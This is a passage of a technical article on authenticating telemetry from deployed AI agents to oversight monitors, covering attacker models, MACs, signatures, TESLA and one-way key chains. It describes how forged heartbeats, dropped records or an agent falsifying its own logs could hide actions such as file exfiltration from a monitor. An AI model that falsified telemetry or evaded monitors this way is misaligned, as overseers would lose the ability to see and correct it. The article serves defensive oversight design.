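# Authenticating continuous telemetry from deployed AI agents to an oversight monitor

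## Agent telemetry, the monitor and the attacker

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. Telemetry is the continuing stream of log records and status messages that reports what the agent does. A monitor, which may be a program or a group of people, receives the stream and decides whether to raise an alarm or intervene. The sender is the program that emits the telemetry and holds the key for authenticating it. It may be part of the agent, though there are good reasons to keep it separate.

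Authenticating telemetry lets the monitor tell the sender's messages from messages that someone else invented or changed. Cryptographers developed most of the methods for other settings, such as multicast (one sender, many receivers), sensor networks, vehicles and radio broadcasts. The assumptions behind these methods do not always hold for agents.

### What the stream contains and who reads it

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording what agents do. This Internet-Draft, revised on 31 August 2026, is a working proposal to the body that publishes internet standards and has no formal standing yet. A record holds the messages to and from the model, the tool calls with their arguments (such as a shell command or file edit), and the results, which can carry a status such as "success" and an error flag. It can also include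 the model's reasoning text, where the provider exposes it, and system events such as session starts and ends, token counts and permission changes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a more security-focused list, which adds permission checks, credential access, newly installed skills (add-on packages that extend an agent), memory updates and network requests.

Live telemetry usually also includes a periodic status message, or heartbeat, which indicates only that the sender is still running and has nothing unusual to report. Birkholz and colleagues leave their set of event types open, so a heartbeat would fit among the system events.

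The first reader of an agent's telemetry is whoever operates the agent. Increasingly, the reader is a model, and He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, design their format for a world in which autonomous agents are the main consumers of operational logs. Model providers also have an interest in the telemetry, but often have limited visibility into it. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. It concluded that effective oversight will need new kinds of post-deployment monitoring infrastructure. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that when one company's agent delegates work to another company's agent, the audit systems on both sides have to produce matching records. A single stream can therefore easily have readers in several organisations.

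OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor used on a long-running model that the company deployed internally. The monitor reviews the agent's entire trajectory as it unfolds, looking for signs that the agent is bypassing a user constraint or safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

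A monitor that has to stop an agent in the middle of a task needs to know within seconds, or at worst minutes, that the agent's records are genuine. The format of Birkholz and colleagues is mainly for people who examine a session afterwards, and it requires implementations to sign a record only once the conversation has ended or at defined checkpoints.

### What a forged message can do

Suppose an agent starts copying customer files to an outside address. Genuine telemetry would show the network requests. An attacker who wants to hide them has to remove the genuine records and replace them with ordinary-looking ones, because a monitor that received both versions would have a contradiction to investigate. If the attacker has stopped the sender, forging is easier because a regular supply of false heartbeats can hide the fact that telemetry has stopped.

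False alarms cause a different kind of harm. OpenAI's monitor can trigger falsely on real data, and a person then has to review the session and decide. An attacker who could insert alarming records could halt an agent at will and take up a reviewer's time each time. Reviewers who have dismissed many false alarms also seem likely to dismiss a true one eventually.

A third danger arises when the monitor is a language model. Birkholz and colleagues warn that malicious prompts preserved in a record may take effect if an AI system later processes it. An attacker can therefore forge a record to manipulate the monitor's judgement. Authentication helps against forged records, but a genuine record of a malicious web page contains the same malicious text.

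### Four cryptographic terms

The tools for keeping forgeries out rest on four ideas.

- A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns a 1,000-byte log record into 32 bytes, and changing one character of the record gives 32 quite different bytes.
- A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. For example, anyone who has a random 32-byte number x can compute SHA-256(x) almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way back from the result to x.
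- A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key, and that the receiver checks by recomputing it with the same key. For example, the sender attaches MAC(k, "tool call 812: success"), and a monitor that also has k repeats the computation and compares.
- A digital signature is a tag that the sender makes with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check but not make. For example, an outside auditor with the sender's public key can verify the record of tool call 812 and still has no means of signing a false one.

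A one-way hash function protects an input x only if nobody can guess x. If x is a four-digit number, an attacker can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for the match.

A bare hash does not authenticate a record, because an attacker who changes the record can also recompute its hash. For example, the format of Birkholz and colleagues allows a SHA-256 hash of the record in a header that the signature does not cover. That hash will catch accidental damage, but the signature is needed to detect deliberate changes.

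Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. This limitation matters little between two parties who trust each other, but it matters a good deal once several monitors hold the same key.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People often call a log "verified" or "trustworthy" without saying in which respect. A monitor might check five different things about a single record such as "14:03:07, tests passed, no files deleted."

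Verifying a record's origin means checking that the stated sender produced it. The name in the record doesn't prove this. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names from an open project for telemetry formats, includes an agent identifier, but it is a plain string that any program can write. Integrity means that nobody changed the record on the way, for instance by turning "3 files deleted" into "no files deleted". A MAC or a signature establishes both origin and integrity because the tag depends on the key and the content, which is probably why the two are so often treated as one.

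Freshness means that the record is recent and not a repeat. If an attacker resends yesterday's "tests passed" record, its tag is still valid, so a monitor that checks only the tag will accept it. A timestamp inside the record helps only to the extent that the sender's clock can be trusted. Birkholz and colleagues note that the signer vouches for its own timestamps and that independent confirmation requires an outside service.

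Completeness is harder, partly because it has two requirements: every message the sender emitted should reach the monitor, and every event that ought to produce a message should produce one. Cryptography can help with the first but can do almost nothing about the second, because a tool call that nobody recorded leaves nothing to authenticate. He and Yu complain that traditional logs lack cryptographic guarantees of provenance or collection completeness. These are best treated as separate problems, because proving where a log came from does not show that it is complete.

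The last property is truth, for example whether the tests actually passed. Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature establishes that the signer produced the record but does not guarantee that its contents are truthful. Their examples include an agent whose visible reasoning diverges from the reasoning that led to its actions. That agent's reasoning entry could be authentic, unaltered, fresh and complete, and still mislead whoever reads it. *AI Identity* states that even an audit trail that faithfully records every action cannot be used to verify that the intent behind the actions was legitimate.

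*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes the standard protocol for authenticating a broadcast stream with keys that the sender publishes after a delay. The protocol guarantees that a receiver never accepts a message as authentic unless the sender sent it. As worded, this guarantee covers origin and integrity, but not messages that never arrive or what the sender chose to write.

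### What the attacker can do

Perrig and colleagues designed TESLA against an attacker who fully controls the network between sender and receivers. They were concerned with multicast packets, but the same attacker model fits telemetry well because telemetry also crosses networks that the monitor does not control.

| Power | Example | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy a tool call that contains a password | Secrecy |
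| Inject | Send an invented "all is well" | Origin |
| Alter | Change "error" to "success" on the way | Integrity |
| Delay | Hold an alarm back for ten minutes | Freshness |
| Replay | Send yesterday's genuine heartbeat again | Freshness |
| Drop | Remove the record of one network request | Completeness |
| Flood | Send false messages in great numbers | The monitor's memory, processing time or attention |

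Authentication does not stop an attacker from reading telemetry, because MACs and signatures leave messages legible. A deployment that sends credentials or personal data in its telemetry therefore also needs encryption. Flooding can succeed even if every false message fails the authentication check, because the monitor still has to store or examine them all.

Perrig and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a fast network with negligible delay and very large, though not unlimited, computing power. The attacker can compute MACs as quickly as anyone, but cannot recover a secret key from the tags made with it. A scheme is insecure against this attacker if its safety depends on the attacker being slow or a few network hops further away.

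All of this describes an outsider, someone on the network path who has no access to the machine where the agent runs. An outsider can still cut the connection. Message tags can't prevent this, and the monitor can at most detect it.

An intruder on the agent's own machine is a different and, for agents, perhaps more pressing problem. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents keep their log in a JSON file (a common plain-text format), which malicious skills or tools can overwrite. An intruder can therefore change a log entry before the sender reads it, without stealing a key. The sender then attaches a valid tag to the false entry, and the monitor accepts it. Birkholz and colleagues state the general rule that nobody can detect changes made before signing. The intruder may also be the agent itself, since, in their words, "an agent that controls its own recording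 can omit or falsify entries."

The usual remedy is to record telemetry where the agent cannot alter it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends that only the runtime (the program that runs the agent) be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or at least reveal tampering. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute NIST wants logging that resists tampering by agent systems; without it, an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover. This is the main reason to make the sender a separate program, ideally one that observes tool calls as they pass instead of relying on the agent's description of them. An attacker who also obtains the sender's key can authenticate any data they choose.

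### A running example

The schemes' overheads and delays are easier to compare using the same figures. In the example here, a sender emits 20 messages a second, each of 1,000 bytes, to three monitors in different organisations, such as the agent's operator, the model's provider and an outside auditor. The figures are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not measurements from a deployment. A machine might send at this rate if it hosts many agent sessions or logs every permission check and network request.

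| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Message rate | | 20 per second |
| Message size | | 1,000 bytes |
| Monitors | | 3 |
| Length of an interval | T_int | 500 ms |
| Worst round trip | | 400 ms |
| Clock bound | D_t | 50 ms |
| Life of one key chain | | 24 hours |
| Keys in the chain | N | 172,800 |

Each monitor receives 20,000 bytes a second, or 1,728,000 messages and about 1.7 gigabytes a day. If the sender transmits a separate copy to each monitor, it sends 60,000 bytes a second in all. These loads are small for modern hardware, but an attacker flooding a monitor with traffic isn't limited to these rates.

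The lower half of the table matters for schemes that change keys over time. An interval is the time during which the sender uses one key, so each key covers ten messages, or 10,000 bytes. The keys form a key chain, in which each key is computed from the next key to be used with a one-way function. At two intervals a second, one day requires 172,800 keys.

The worst round trip is the longest time that a message and its reply should take between the sender and any monitor. It is 400 ms, which is below the 500 ms that internet round trips rarely exceed while routing remains stable, according to Perrig and colleagues (2005).

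The clock bound is the furthest the sender's clock can be ahead of a monitor's. When a monitor's clock shows exactly 14:03:07, the sender's clock may show any earlier time, but it can be at most 50 ms ahead.

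## Shared keys, signatures and the number of verifiers

With delayed disclosure, the method behind TESLA, the sender publishes each MAC key some time after using it. Everyone can then use the key to check the old messages, but not to pass off a new one as the sender's. Agent telemetry needs this method only if more than one party checks the stream, those parties might deceive one another, a separate tag for each would add too much data, and signatures are too slow. For much agent telemetry, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

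### One trusted monitor

If only the agent's operator reads the telemetry, the sender can attach a shared-key MAC to every message and the monitor can check each one on arrival. The monitor has no reason to wait, because only it and the sender hold the key, and it gains nothing by forging messages to itself. In their description of TESLA, Perrig and colleagues also say that a shared-key MAC is enough between one sender and one receiver. Standard protocols such as TLS and IPsec already provide this.

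Two programs using TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, agree on fresh secret keys when they connect, then use those keys to encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. TLS also numbers its records, so an attacker can't replay one or remove one from the middle of a connection unnoticed. In ordinary web use, however, only the server proves its identity. A monitor that accepts TLS connections from anyone therefore can't identify the sender of the telemetry unless the sender presents a certificate or some other credential of its own.

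"One monitor" here means one trusted party, which may run many machines, so an operator with three copies of its monitor can give all three the same key. Perrig and colleagues accept a common group key for the same reason, and consider TESLA's source authentication necessary only when other group members might impersonate the sender.

### Several monitors with one key

*Multicast Security* (Canetti, Garay and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes group authenticity, which means that some member of the group sent the message, from source authenticity, which identifies the sender. A key that several monitors share gives only group authenticity.

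If the three monitors in the running example share one key, an intruder who copies it from the auditor can send false heartbeats to the operator's monitor. The model's provider could also invent a record of misuse and send it to the auditor in the sender's name. Even if everyone holding the key is honest, an intruder needs to compromise only the least protected monitor to forge telemetry.

The operator probably runs the sender, so it controls the sender's key under any scheme. Changing the type of tag will not stop an operator from sending false telemetry through its own sender.

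The sender can prevent monitors from impersonating it by computing a separate MAC for each monitor, signing every message, or using delayed key disclosure.

### A separate MAC for each monitor

The simplest remedy is for the sender to share a different key with each monitor and attach one tag per key. Each monitor checks only its own tag. Monitors that pool their keys still can't deceive a monitor outside their group, because they don't have its key.

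HMAC, the usual way to build a MAC from a hash function, produces a 32-byte tag with SHA-256. Designers often shorten the tag to 16 bytes, which gives an attacker a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing it. Three 16-byte tags add 48 bytes to each 1,000-byte message, or about 83 megabytes a day.

The sender needs to attach all three tags only if the monitors read the same copy, for example from a broadcast or a shared log store. If it sends each monitor a separate copy, each copy needs only one tag. Three TLS connections are then enough, and the overhead per copy does not grow with the number of monitors.

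### The lower bound on short tags

When all receivers get the same copy of a message, the total length of its tags grows in proportion to the number of receivers, n. In *Lower Bounds for Multicast Message Authentication* (2001), Boneh, Durfee and Franklin studied whether one short tag could serve every receiver instead. Each receiver would check the tag with its own secret key, and no coalition of receivers could forge a tag that fooled anyone outside the coalition. They proved that a scheme with such a tag slightly shorter than n bits could be turned into a digital signature scheme.

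The proof shows how to do the conversion. The signer generates a sender key and n receiver keys, picks a random subset of the receivers, and publishes that subset's keys as the public key. To sign a message, the signer computes the multicast tag. A verifier accepts the signature if the tag is valid under every published key.

A forger knows the published keys, so it is in the same position as a dishonest coalition of the receivers who hold them. A forged tag that was also valid for a receiver outside the coalition would break the multicast MAC, which is assumed to be infeasible. The forger therefore needs a tag that is valid for all the receivers whose keys were published and for no others.

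Such a tag probably doesn't exist. For any given message, each possible tag is valid for exactly one set of receivers. If tags are n − m bits long, there are at most 2^(n−m) of them, and so at most 2^(n−m) such sets. The signer chose from 2^n subsets, so the chance of having picked one of these sets is at most

2^(n−m) / 2^n = 2^(−m).

At m = 80 the risk is negligible. If the attacker can also choose which message to forge, the proof requires a larger m, and Boneh and colleagues use m = 240 with a 160-bit hash function.

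Short multicast MACs may still exist, but finding a fast one would also mean finding a fast signature scheme, which Boneh and colleagues thought unlikely without an unexpected advance in signature design. The theorem places no constraint on a system with three monitors. With m = 80, it applies to a 64-byte (512-bit) tag only when there are at least 592 receivers.

One of the two ways around the bound is to use time. Boneh and colleagues note that schemes with loosely synchronised clocks can have shorter tags, because the bound assumes a MAC with no clock. Delayed disclosure is such a scheme, which explains its appeal for broadcasts to very large audiences.

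The other option is to protect only against small coalitions. If coalitions have at most κ receivers, the limit grows roughly as κ log n, so it rises slowly as receivers join. Canetti and colleagues had already built a scheme of this kind. The sender holds many keys and gives each receiver a random selection, so a small coalition is unlikely to hold every key that another receiver has. The sender attaches a single bit of MAC output for each key, and each receiver checks the bits for the keys it has. Their example for coalitions of up to ten receivers uses 760 keys, gives each receiver 76 of them, and has a 760-bit tag. A given forgery has about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, which is far weaker protection than a 16-byte tag gives.

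### What signatures cost now

Canetti and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid the time it took to make signatures. They put the speed of RSA with 1,024-bit keys at 50 signatures a second on a 200 MHz PowerPC, a machine they considered fast. Signing the running example's 20 messages a second would have taken 40 per cent of that machine's processor time.

In 2005, Perrig and colleagues still wrote that symmetric (shared-key) cryptography was generally "3 to 5 orders of magnitude more efficient" than public-key cryptography. They thought signing every packet restricted a scheme to low-rate streams and powerful workstations.

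Ed25519 is a signature scheme that uses elliptic curves and has 64-byte signatures. A large enough quantum computer, if one were built, could break both Ed25519 and RSA. ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures, should resist quantum computers, but even its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, has 2,420-byte signatures.

eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026) gives median times in processor cycles for 59-byte messages on a 2022 Intel laptop processor. Its figures for ML-DSA-44 are for Dilithium2, the version that preceded the standard. The parent project, eBACS (2026), also covers hash functions, and the eBACS figure for SHA-256 on a 2021 AMD processor is 2.02 cycles per byte for long messages. HMAC-SHA-256 on a 1,000-byte message has to process 19 blocks of 64 bytes, which comes to about 2,460 cycles.

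| Operation | Cycles | Time at 1.6 GHz | Multiple of one HMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256, 1,000 bytes (estimate) | 2,460 | 1.5 µs | 1 |
| Ed25519, sign | 42,099 | 26 µs | 17 |
| Ed25519, verify | 131,936 | 82 µs | 54 |
| ML-DSA-44, sign | 142,977 | 89 µs | 58 |
| ML-DSA-44, verify | 71,862 | 45 µs | 29 |
| RSA-2048, sign | 2,795,158 | 1,747 µs | 1,100 |
| RSA-2048, verify | 44,300 | 28 µs | 18 |

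The processors and message lengths differ, so the ratios are meaningful only as rough estimates. For Ed25519 and ML-DSA the gap is now between one and two orders of magnitude. It is wider for very short messages, such as heartbeats, because an HMAC takes much less time on a short message than on a long one, while a signature takes almost the same time on both. At 59 bytes an HMAC takes perhaps 650 cycles, and verifying an Ed25519 signature takes about 200 times as many.

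Much of the change since 2005 seems to come from the choice of algorithm. RSA-2048 signing still takes about 1,100 times as much computation as HMAC, which is within the range that Perrig and colleagues gave.

Measurements on a single system also suggest that signing is much slower than authenticating with a shared key. *OpenSSL 3.5/3.6 vs 3.4*, a personal and preliminary benchmark of a widely used cryptographic library, lists 45,000 signatures a second for ECDSA P-256, another elliptic-curve scheme. For AES-256-GCM, a shared-key cipher that both encrypts and authenticates, it lists 3.98 gigabytes a second in 1-kilobyte blocks. If both tests used the same number of cores, the library can encrypt and authenticate almost 90 blocks in the time it takes to make one signature.

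Other measurements of ML-DSA-44 are slower than those of eBATS, but the difference is too small to matter here. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reports 185 µs to sign, and *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026) reports 281 µs to sign and 97.5 µs to verify. Even at 281 µs, signing 20 messages a second would occupy about 0.6 per cent of one processor core, compared with about 0.05 per cent for Ed25519 at the speed in the table. Formatting a record adds some time, but *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) found a median of only 40 µs to produce a small digital credential with an Ed25519 signature in the fastest of three formats.

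The old argument still holds on very small devices. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) tested a 125 MHz microcontroller, which took an average of 158.9 milliseconds to make an ML-DSA-44 signature and 44.0 to verify one. Such a chip could sign only about six messages a second. Signing time also varies widely, because the algorithm discards any candidate signature that could leak information about the key and tries again. In a run of 10,000 signatures, the slowest one per cent took at least 584 milliseconds each. A sensor network may well have to use such hardware, but an AI agent's telemetry usually comes from a server.

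### Choosing by the number of monitors

These are the costs in the running example if the three monitors read one common copy of the stream:

| Scheme | Bytes added per message | Added per day | When a monitor can check | Can a monitor impersonate the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared MAC key | 16 | 28 MB | At once | Yes |
| One MAC per monitor | 48 | 83 MB | At once | No |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 | 111 MB | At once | No |
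| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 | 4.2 GB | At once | No |
| Delayed disclosure | 16, plus published keys | 28 MB, plus published keys | After the sender publishes the key | No |

Separate 16-byte tags for four monitors take up as much space as one Ed25519 signature, and tags for five or more take up more. The tags together stay smaller than one ML-DSA-44 signature for up to 151 monitors.

The sender's computing time gives a different threshold. Computing a full HMAC for each monitor takes as much work as one Ed25519 signature when there are about 17 monitors. Canetti and colleagues point out that the sender can hash the message once and compute all the MACs on the short hash, which raises the threshold to roughly 80 by the same estimate. Their own 760-key scheme has lost its main advantage, since 760 steps of SHA-256 take about 98,000 cycles, more than twice as long as an Ed25519 signature,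 and its tag is 31 bytes longer than the signature.

Key management is probably a stronger reason to stop using separate MACs. The sender has to store a secret key for each monitor and agree on it before sending anything that monitor will check, so an auditor who joins in March can't verify February's tags. With signatures, anyone who has an authentic copy of the public key can check any record at any time. Separate MACs therefore suit two to four monitors that the sender knows in advance, while signatures are usually better for a larger or changing group.

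The main problem with ML-DSA is that its signatures would add more than twice the volume of the telemetry itself. Falcon-512, another post-quantum scheme, has smaller signatures of about 666 bytes, and a sender can also use one signature to cover many messages. Live monitoring needs post-quantum signatures less urgently than archives do, because someone who forges a signature in 2040 can't influence a decision that a monitor made in 2026.

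Signatures are therefore fast enough for a stream like the running example. Delayed disclosure is still worth considering for weak devices, for large audiences that need small post-quantum tags, and for monitors that face floods of invalid signatures, since rejecting an invalid signature takes far more computation than rejecting an invalid MAC.

### Telemetry that passes through relays

So far we have assumed that the sender transmits directly to its monitors. Telemetry often takes a longer route, perhaps through a collector that gathers records from many programs, then a message queue and a cloud logging service. TLS protects each connection separately, so the collector decrypts each record and re-encrypts it under different keys for the next connection. A compromised collector can change "error" to "success" between those two steps, and the monitor's TLS connection will still be valid.

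Perrig and colleagues give the general rule that when one program verifies messages and another uses them, the two need a trusted channel. Otherwise, messages can bypass the verifier and reach an application that assumes they have been checked.

If the monitor doesn't trust the relays, the sender has to authenticate the messages themselves. It attaches a tag to each record before sending it, and the monitor checks the tag. With a single monitor, a MAC is enough, provided that only the sender and the monitor have the key. An untrusted relay therefore requires message-level authentication, but not necessarily signatures or delayed disclosure. TLS remains useful on each connection because it keeps the contents secret from outsiders.

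A tag covers an exact sequence of bytes, so a relay that renames a field or reorders the entries will make a genuine record fail the check, even without an attack. The usual solution is to carry the original bytes unchanged alongside any reformatted copy kept for searching.

A shared-key MAC or a signature remains valid even if a queue holds the message for an hour, but under delayed key disclosure the message has to arrive before its key becomes public. Perrig and colleagues warn that TESLA performs much worse on top of software that buffers heavily and hides the true arrival times.

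### Proof for a third party

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files, the operator denies it, and the auditor wants to use a record of the deletion to convince a court. This requires non-repudiation, the property that a receiver can prove a message's origin to a third party.

A signature can prove to a court that telemetry came from the sender, because the auditor could not have made the signature with the public key alone. A shared-key MAC can't prove this, because the auditor has the same key and could have made the tag. The auditor knows that the sender made it, but the court has only the auditor's word for that. A recording of a TLS connection has the same weakness, because the auditor had the session keys.

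With delayed disclosure, even more parties can forge a record. Suppose the sender tags the deletion record at 14:03:07 and publishes the key at 14:03:08. Anyone who has seen the key can then write "no files deleted", compute a correct tag for it, and claim that it dates from 14:03:07. Both records now have valid tags, so the auditor can tell them apart only by remembering which one arrived before the key became public, and a court cannot check that memory. Perrig and colleagues write that each receiver can know that a stream is authentic but "cannot prove this to a third party."

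A trusted timestamping service could partly fix this. If it signs a statement that the record and its tag existed at 14:03:07.5, before the key was published, then only someone who already had the key could have made the tag. The court then has to trust the service's signature and clock. The auditor also has to request the timestamp before the key is published, when the auditor can't yet check the record.

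Not everyone wants non-repudiation. Boneh and colleagues call signatures overkill for multicast integrity, partly because signatures provide non-repudiation even when nobody needs it. A company that signs its telemetry gives every monitor evidence that would remain convincing if it leaked. The company might prefer that an outside monitor be able to raise an alarm without being able to prove the telemetry's contents to others.

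## One-way key chains

A sender that uses delayed disclosure needs a new key for every interval, and monitors must be able to verify that each published key is genuine. A one-way key chain needs only one signature a day for this, and a monitor can compute any key it missed from a later one. If the sender signed every key instead, the running example would need 172,800 signatures a day, totaling 11 megabytes with Ed25519 or 418 megabytes with ML-DSA-44, and a monitor that missed a key could never check the messages from that interval.

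### Building the chain

The sender builds the chain backwards, starting with the last key it will use.

1. It decides how many intervals the chain will cover, N.
2. It picks K_N, the seed of the chain, at random.
3. It computes each earlier key from the next one, K_i = F(K_{i+1}), down to K_0. F is a one-way function.
4. It delivers K_0, the commitment, to every monitor in a way that proves its origin, usually with a signature.
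5. It uses K_1 in the first interval, K_2 in the second, and so on up to K_N.

A chain for four intervals looks like this, with each arrow standing for one application of F:

K_4 → K_3 → K_2 → K_1 → K_0

Anyone who has K_2 can compute K_1 and K_0, but would have to invert F to get K_3. Because the sender publishes the keys in the order K_1, K_2, K_3, each new key reveals only keys that are already public.

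Perrig and colleagues build F from a pseudo-random function f, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. They set F(k) = f_k(0), so the chain key k is the key of f and the input is always 0. In the running example, f could be HMAC-SHA-256 with its output cut to 16 bytes.

The commitment must be authentic but doesn't have to be secret. The monitor also needs an authentic copy of the schedule, which consists of the start time, interval length, number of keys and disclosure delay. The sender can sign the schedule together with K_0.

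### Checking a published key

A monitor stores the latest key it has accepted. If that key is K_100 and a supposed K_101 arrives, the monitor applies F to the new key and compares the result with K_100. If they match, it accepts K_101 and stores it in place of K_100.

The same check works across gaps. If the monitor has K_j and receives K_i, it tests whether

K_j = F^(i−j)(K_i),

where F^n means applying F n times. Suppose the network loses K_101 to K_108, and the next key to arrive is K_109. The monitor applies F nine times, which gives K_108, K_107 and so on down to K_100. If the last result matches the stored key, K_109 is genuine and so are the eight keys the monitor computed on the way. It can now check the messages it kept from all nine intervals without asking the sender to repeat anything.

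The check takes more computation as the gap grows, so a monitor needs a limit on how far ahead a claimed key may be. Otherwise an attacker could send a false key with a very high interval number and make the monitor do a long, useless computation.

### Lamport's passwords and S/KEY

The idea comes from computer logins. In *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, Lamport (1981) wanted a user to be able to log in a thousand times over a line that an eavesdropper could read. He considered storing a separate check value for each password on the computer, but this took a lot of storage on both sides. The user could instead send the check value for the next password during each session, but one lost or altered message would then break the sequence.

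Lamport started from a secret x and made the i-th password F^(1000−i)(x). The user first delivers F^1000(x) to the computer, perhaps in person. The computer then needs to store only the last password it accepted, because each password serves as the check value for the next. If their counts differ, the computer can find the gap by applying F a few more times. After a crash, the computer can skip ahead and request a password that the user can't have sent yet, so an eavesdropper's recordings are useless.

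*The S/KEY One-Time Password System* (Haller, 1995) describes a Unix login system that Bellcore, an American telecommunications research company, based on the scheme. The passwords were 64 bits long, and users could type them as six short English words. The host stored no secrets, so an intruder who copied its password file still couldn't log in.

Haller acknowledged that S/KEY did not protect against attackers who could intercept and change traffic. Such an attacker could hold back a fresh password and use it before the user's login went through. TESLA avoids this problem because its sender publishes a key only after using it, whereas an S/KEY user has to reveal a password to log in.

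### A separate key for the tags

The sender derives a separate MAC key from K_i and computes its tags with that key. The derivation is K'_i = F'(K_i), where F' is a different one-way function that Perrig and colleagues define as F'(k) = f'_k(1). They warn that using one key both to extend the chain and to tag messages could create a weakness.

Suppose a designer skips this step and uses HMAC, cut to 16 bytes, both to derive the chain keys and to tag messages. Then K_100 is HMAC(K_101, "0"), which is also the correct tag for the message "0" in interval 101. Once K_100 is published, and while K_101 is still secret, an attacker can send "0" with K_100 as its tag, and the monitor will later accept it as a genuine message from interval 101. This is a forgery, though a bare "0" may be harmless as a telemetry record.

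Deriving a separate key requires one extra computation per interval from the sender and no extra bandwidth. When K_i arrives, the monitor checks it against the chain and computes K'_i from it.

### How a key chain differs from a linked log

The term "hash chain" can mean either a one-way key chain or a linked log. *Binary Pebbling Algorithms for In-Place Reversal of One-Way Hash Chains* (2018) is about key chains, but it calls Bitcoin's blockchain probably the best-known hash chain, and a blockchain is closer to a linked log.

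In a linked log, record 812 contains the hash of record 811, which contains the hash of record 810. The log grows forwards as events happen, and its hashes depend on what the records contain. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone can add a record, or change an old one and recompute all the hashes after it. A reader can detect the change only by comparing the log with an authentic copy of a later hash.

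A sender generates its whole key chain before it sends the first message, and the keys do not depend on what the messages contain. Because the chain's later values are secret, it lets a monitor check where a record came from. A sender can also use a linked log, which helps a reader notice that someone has removed or altered a record.

### Storing the chain

The sender computes the keys from K_N down but uses them from K_1 up, so it has to either store them or recompute them. Storing all 172,800 keys of 16 bytes takes about 2.8 megabytes. Storing only K_N takes 16 bytes, but the sender must then apply F 172,799 times to get K_1. At about 650 cycles for each short HMAC, this takes roughly 70 milliseconds on a 1.6 GHz processor. A server could use either method, so methods that need less memory or computation matter mainly for small devices and much longer chains.

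As a compromise, Lamport suggested storing every k-th value. If the sender keeps one key in every 416, it stores 416 keys, or 6.7 kilobytes, and never needs more than 415 applications of F to reach any key. The product of the two numbers is roughly N. Jakobsson writes in *Fractal Hash Sequence Representation and Traversal* that memory times computation grew in proportion to N in all earlier methods. He reduced the growth to the square of log N by moving the stored keys as the sender works through the chain.

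In a chain of 16 keys, for example, the sender begins with K_1, K_2, K_4, K_8 and K_16 in memory. It uses K_1 and K_2 directly and computes K_3 from K_4. To get K_5, it applies F three times to K_8 and stores K_6, which it computes on the way and will need next. To get K_9, it starts from K_16 and stores K_12 and K_10 on the way. The stored keys are therefore always closest together just ahead of the current position.

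This simple version has occasional long delays. In a chain of 2^18 keys, the sender would have to apply F 131,071 times at the halfway point. Jakobsson's method avoids these delays by starting to move each stored key well before the sender needs it. For a chain of 2^k keys, it stores k + 1 keys and applies F at most k − 1 times per interval.

Coppersmith and Jakobsson (2002), in *Almost Optimal Hash Sequence Traversal*, roughly halved the computation in exchange for storing a few more keys. *Binary Pebbling Algorithms* describes a schedule that achieves the same saving without the extra storage. A chain of 172,800 keys fits within 2^18, so k is 18 for the last three methods here:

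| Method | Keys stored | Memory | Most applications of F for one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every key | 172,800 | 2.8 MB | 0 |
| Store only K_N | 1 | 16 bytes | 172,799 |
| Store one key in 416 | 416 | 6.7 kB | 415 |
| Fractal method | 19 | 304 bytes | 17 |
| Almost optimal method | 23 | 368 bytes | 9 |
| Optimal binary schedule | 19 | 304 bytes | 9 |

Coppersmith and Jakobsson proved that no method can improve on theirs by more than a factor of about two. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains applied to digital chains* (2007) gives their lower bound on the number of stored keys multiplied by the number of applications of F as (log n)²/4. For 2^18 keys the bound is 81, compared with 19 × 9 = 171 for the best schedule in the table.

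The sender must keep every stored key secret until publishing it, because anyone who steals one can compute all the keys before it. In *Construction and Traversal of Hash Chain with Public Links*, Goyal (2004) considers this requirement undesirable for several applications and proposes inserting a "breakpoint" after a fixed number of links, so that the sender can store the intermediate values publicly.

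### Attacks on short keys

Long chains are slightly easier to attack than a single application of F. Different keys can have the same image under F, so each application leaves fewer possible values. Kwon and Hong (2010), in *Secure and Efficient Broadcast Authentication in Wireless Sensor Networks*, calculate that after 16 applications of a random function only about 11 per cent of values remain possible. An attacker can exploit this by applying F repeatedly to one guess instead of making a fresh guess each time. *Binary Pebbling Algorithms* puts the work of inverting the end of a chain of n 128-bit keys at about 2^128/n. For the running example this is about 2^111, which is still far from feasible.

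S/KEY used 64-bit passwords so that people could type them. Designers of sensor networks chose 64-bit keys because packets were tiny and each key needed to stay secret only briefly. This looked safe because nobody could search 2^64 keys in 200 milliseconds.

Kwon and Hong showed that the attacker could do most of the computation in advance. They targeted µTESLA, a version of TESLA for sensor networks, with 200-millisecond intervals and a new chain every hour. They looked for the key 16 intervals ahead of the latest published one, because recovering the next key would have left no time to use it. If H stands for 16 applications of F, the attacker needs a value x for which H(x) is the latest published key.

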